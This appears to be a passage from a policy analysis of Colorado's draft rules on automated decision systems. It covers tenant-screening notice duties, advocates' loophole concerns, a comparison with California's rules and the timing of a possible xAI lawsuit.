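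The objection based on the wording is weak, because "rental history" is a category of data and the broker that sold it is a source, and a notice can usefully include both. A tenant with a false eviction on her record needs the broker's name to get it corrected everywhere. The practical objection is stronger, because a landlord may know which screening company it pays but not which of a dozen brokers supplied that company. The draft would have given the landlord 15 days to list every third party holding the relevant data. Crenshaw suggested allowing 45 days and requiring the deployer to name only the party that supplied it directly, which would still give the tenant a company to contact first.

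On the other side, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments on the day of the hearing that gave the same warning about evasion as Kara Williams's testimony. The narrower test for influence is a loophole, because a company benefits from showing that a qualified person could have decided differently. A coalition that included EPIC and the Consumer Federation made nearly the same point in 2024 about New York City's ordinance on hiring software.

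### The comparison with California

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked in July for a threshold closer to the one in California, where new rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's October draft used similar considerations to decide whether an output was too minor to count. CCIA therefore got part of what it wanted, although the draft still presumed influence in many cases unless the company showed otherwise.

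California is a less favorable model for industry in other respects. Businesses covered by its rules generally have to let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions for uses such as hiring. They must also explain in their advance notice what kinds of personal information affect the output and what role a human plays. In Colorado, a company can meet the advance notice requirement by posting that it uses such technology and how to learn more, and the act gives people no right to opt out.

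Small companies would benefit more from California's rules, which exempt a business that has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and does not earn most of its revenue from selling personal information. The Colorado act has no size exemption and also covers nonprofits. A landlord with three employees that uses software to screen tenants therefore has the same duty to send notices as a landlord with three thousand.

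The attorney general does not appear to have published final rules by early December 2026. Once he does, xAI will have 28 days under the April agreement to ask the court to block the law. If he waits until the deadline of 1 January, the company could file as late as 29 January, four weeks after the act takes effect.
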